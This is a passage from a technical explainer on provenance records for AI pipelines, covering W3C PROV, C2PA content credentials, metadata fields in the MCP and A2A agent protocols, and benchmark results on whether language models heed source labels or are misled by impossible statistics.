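Developers don't have to invent a format. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general one more than a decade ago. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of anything from a web page to a car with three core types:

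- An entity is a thing with a history, such as the scan or the renewal date.
- An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as the extraction.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened, such as the extractor or the company that runs it.

Seven core relations connect the core types. In the contract example, the extraction used the scan and generated the date, the date derives from the scan, and the extractor acted on behalf of the company. The standard also lets developers record the provenance of a provenance record, so a reader can find out who wrote the record. The core types and relations don't include a probability, but developers can extend the format for their own field.

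Derivation is harder to establish for language models than for ordinary software. W3C points out that a painting doesn't derive from paint the artist mixed but never applied. Similarly, a log can show that the summariser received 1,000 dates, but not which of them influenced a particular sentence. The standard leaves developers to work that out. They can ask the summariser to name its sources, but its answer is also model output and may be wrong.

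*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the format to AI agents by adding types for the agent, each tool it runs, each call to a model, the prompt and the response. A developer adds a short marker to each tool's code and wraps the model in a recording program, which captures the inputs and outputs automatically.

Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, and GPT-4o chooses one for the next layer. Each choice influences later ones, so one mistake can affect the rest of the object. With the full record, an engineer can trace a bad choice back to the prompt and sensor data, or forward to every layer it affected.

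Souza and colleagues demonstrated such searches on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection was still under development. They did not measure whether engineers found errors faster or whether the agent chose better settings. A trace of this kind doesn't mark which choices were wrong, so it is most useful once someone suspects an error.

### Signed origin is not truth

Anyone who can edit a provenance record can falsify it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard that makes such edits detectable. Its Content Credentials can accompany images, video, audio and documents, and contain statements about where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was used.

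The software that creates the credential computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It then signs the credential with a private key, and other programs can verify the signature with the matching public key. If someone altered the scan of contract 4471 after signing, its hash would no longer match the one in the credential.

A valid signature shows who signed the credential and that nobody has changed the file or the credential since. C2PA states that provenance alone can't establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". If the extractor misreads a date and signs it, the signature will still be valid.

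Credentials can also be incomplete or missing. An editor may crop a photograph with software that doesn't update the credential, and anyone can remove the credential from a file. Invisible watermarks can help a program find a copy of the credential stored elsewhere.

Combining files creates another gap, because the new file's credential can list the older files as ingredients and include their credentials, but it usually doesn't include the files themselves. A later reader can't recompute their hashes and has to rely on a note that the software checked them when it added the files. A pipeline's summary has the same limitation if it links to checks on documents that the receiver can't open.

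### What agent protocols have room for

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools such as databases. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. The current version of the protocol, released in July 2026, has no standard field for how likely a result is to be right or for the source of an individual claim.

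According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's result can include notes about its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed. The result can also link to a file, but nothing connects a particular claim to a passage in that file. A developer can write an output schema that requires the tool to return a source and a probability.

The protocol also has a general space for extra data, where one standard entry gives the name and version of the server, the program that provides the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the sender reports this information itself and that the protocol doesn't verify it. The record of which server produced a result is therefore also an unchecked claim.

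Custom entries work best when one organisation controls both ends of the connection, because off-the-shelf programs won't read entries they don't recognise, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March blog post. At the time, GitHub and OpenAI had drafted a proposal for standard trust and sensitivity labels, and a working group planned to discuss whether labels should apply to tools' responses as well as to the tools themselves.

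Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents that pass tasks to one another. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists free-form metadata fields for messages, finished outputs and their parts, but no dedicated field for source or confidence. An agent can sign the card that describes its identity and skills, but that signature does not cover its answers.

A2A lets an agent make a record compulsory. The agent can declare an extension as required, and any client that uses the agent must then understand and comply with that extension. Two companies could define an extension for provenance and refuse connections from clients that don't support it.

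A company may not want to reveal how its agent works. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle of "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate without sharing their plans or the workings of their tools. An agent following this principle can still keep a limited record of its sources. For example, it can disclose that a date comes from page 12 of a contract without disclosing its prompt, but the receiver will then have less information for judging the agent's method.

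### Whether the next model uses the record

A record helps only if it changes what the receiver does. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested this with claims that each appear on several web pages but come from a single weak source. In their example, every page gives 1204 as the year the fictional town of Veramoor was founded, but the chain of citations ends at an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing.

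The researchers wrote 100 such cases about invented subjects, so models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They matched 96 of them with cases in which at least two independent primary records supported the claim. Twelve models read the pages and answered a question, and a model judge decided whether each answer presented the claim as established. In a third version of each case, one page had an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source. The table shows eight of the models.

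| Model | Weak claims called established | Weak claims called established, with editor's note | Well-supported claims called established |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 79% |

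A plain note about the source nearly eliminated the error, even in the weakest models. The strongest models did well without a note, but some of them were reacting to the original source's wording, such as the forum writer's admission. When the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed the shared source, Haiku and Sonnet called most of the weak claims established. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus treated one shared source very differently from two independent ones.

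The researchers also tested handoffs between pipeline steps. When they asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it recognised 97 of the 100 weak cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, it called the claim established in 76 of 100 answers. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3.

GPT-4o called 72% of the weak claims established even when it answered from the full pages, so the summary was hardly worse than the pages. Jiao and colleagues nevertheless attribute the error to the handoff. Most of the benefit seems to come from explicitly asking about the source and recording the answer. This fits the finding in the code audits that models often check a claim only when asked.

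The form of the provenance information also mattered. GPT-4o-mini still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established when given the full network of citations, but none when given the conclusion about those citations. A PROV-style graph may therefore do little to help a weak receiving model unless another component first works out what the graph implies.

When a correct conclusion was attached to each claim, four OpenAI models that had often made the error called none of 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. The results were the same whether the conclusion was in a JSON field or a standard sentence. The 384 acceptances show that the label didn't simply make the models doubt everything.

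By contrast, the agents described earlier adopted false search results almost as often when the results had a reliability score of 0.10 as when they had a score of 0.95. One likely reason is that a conclusion about the sources is easier to act on than a bare number. Another is that the receivers in the handoff test had only a short briefing and the conclusion, with no persuasive pages that could outweigh it. A wrong conclusion is also dangerous in that situation, because the receiver has nothing to check it against.

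Asking a model to judge the sources doesn't always help. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b rewrote its answers to questions about common misconceptions. Having a model first rate how trustworthy the documents were raised the score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Impossible figures in a convincing record

A detailed record can also earn trust that its contents don't deserve. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The researchers varied whether one source presented its figure as a bare claim, with a plausible method, with a method and valid statistics, or with the same method and impossible statistics.

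They measured how far the model's estimate *ŷ* moved from the average *c* of the other sources to this source's figure *a*:

$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat y-c}{a-c}.$$

In one case, one analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the analyst's margin of error as suspiciously small but still estimated retention at 52% to 55%. The middle of that range is about 86% of the way from the other sources' figure to the analyst's, which gives an SPI of about 0.86.

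The analyst had reported a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. In a simple random sample of 2,400 customers, the sample size in the experiment, the margin should be about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49\times0.51}{2400}}\approx 2\text{ percentage points}$$

on either side, not 0.03. When the researchers showed models a similar claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. Across all the scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

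Warnings in the prompt gave mixed results. Telling Sonnet exactly which statistical errors to look for reduced its SPI from 0.64 to 0.19 for impossible statistics, but also from 0.72 to 0.42 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts produce general scepticism instead of better judgement. GPT-5.4 looks like a partial exception, since its SPI fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. However, a developer will rarely know in advance which error to describe.

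Filling in the method and calibration fields of a provenance record may make a claim more persuasive even if the entries are nonsense. A program can catch some of these cases by recomputing a margin of error from the sample size, confirming that the cited page exists, and rejecting a "computed" claim that has no links to its inputs.

### Costs, precision and badges

Keeping a full record for every claim could cost more than it saves. Storage is cheap, and software such as PROV-AGENT can capture much of the history automatically, but paying people to check claims is expensive. If checking one date takes three minutes, the test of 200 dates in the example takes ten hours, and the company has to repeat it when it changes the extractor. It makes sense to keep full records only for claims that trigger an expensive or irreversible action, and to store just a source and a record number for the rest.

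The probability can also look more exact than it is. With 180 right dates out of 200, the same formula gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 94%, so an entry of "90.3%" would be more precise than the test supports. The record should give the range or the size of the test. If nobody has run a test, "unknown" is better than a default such as 90%, because a receiver that relies on the number may do worse with a false value than with none.

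Fields that nobody reads are a more serious problem. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer of MCP, said of one proposal for new labels that it was unclear how a program would behave differently when it saw them. A developer can likewise ask how each field of a provenance record would change a program's behavior. For example, ordinary software can hold a cancellation for a clerk if the "person" check is "none", or recheck every date from a faulty batch of scans. These rules work even if the language models in the pipeline don't use the record.

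Summaries can drop records just as they drop hedges, so records are safest outside the text that models rewrite. Each claim can have a number that points to its record, and a script can compare the numbers before and after each handoff. When a sentence arrives without a number, the script can mark its origin as unknown or return it to the summariser. This check catches missing numbers, but not numbers the summariser attached to the wrong sentence.

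Finally, a signature can make a claim seem more trustworthy than it is, much as invented citations swayed model judges. Under the C2PA standard, programs mark verified content with a badge or icon to show that the file and its history are authentic and intact. A hurried manager could easily take such a badge on a summary to mean that the dates are right. The display should state separately who signed the record and who checked the claim, for example: "Signed by the extraction service. No person has checked this date."
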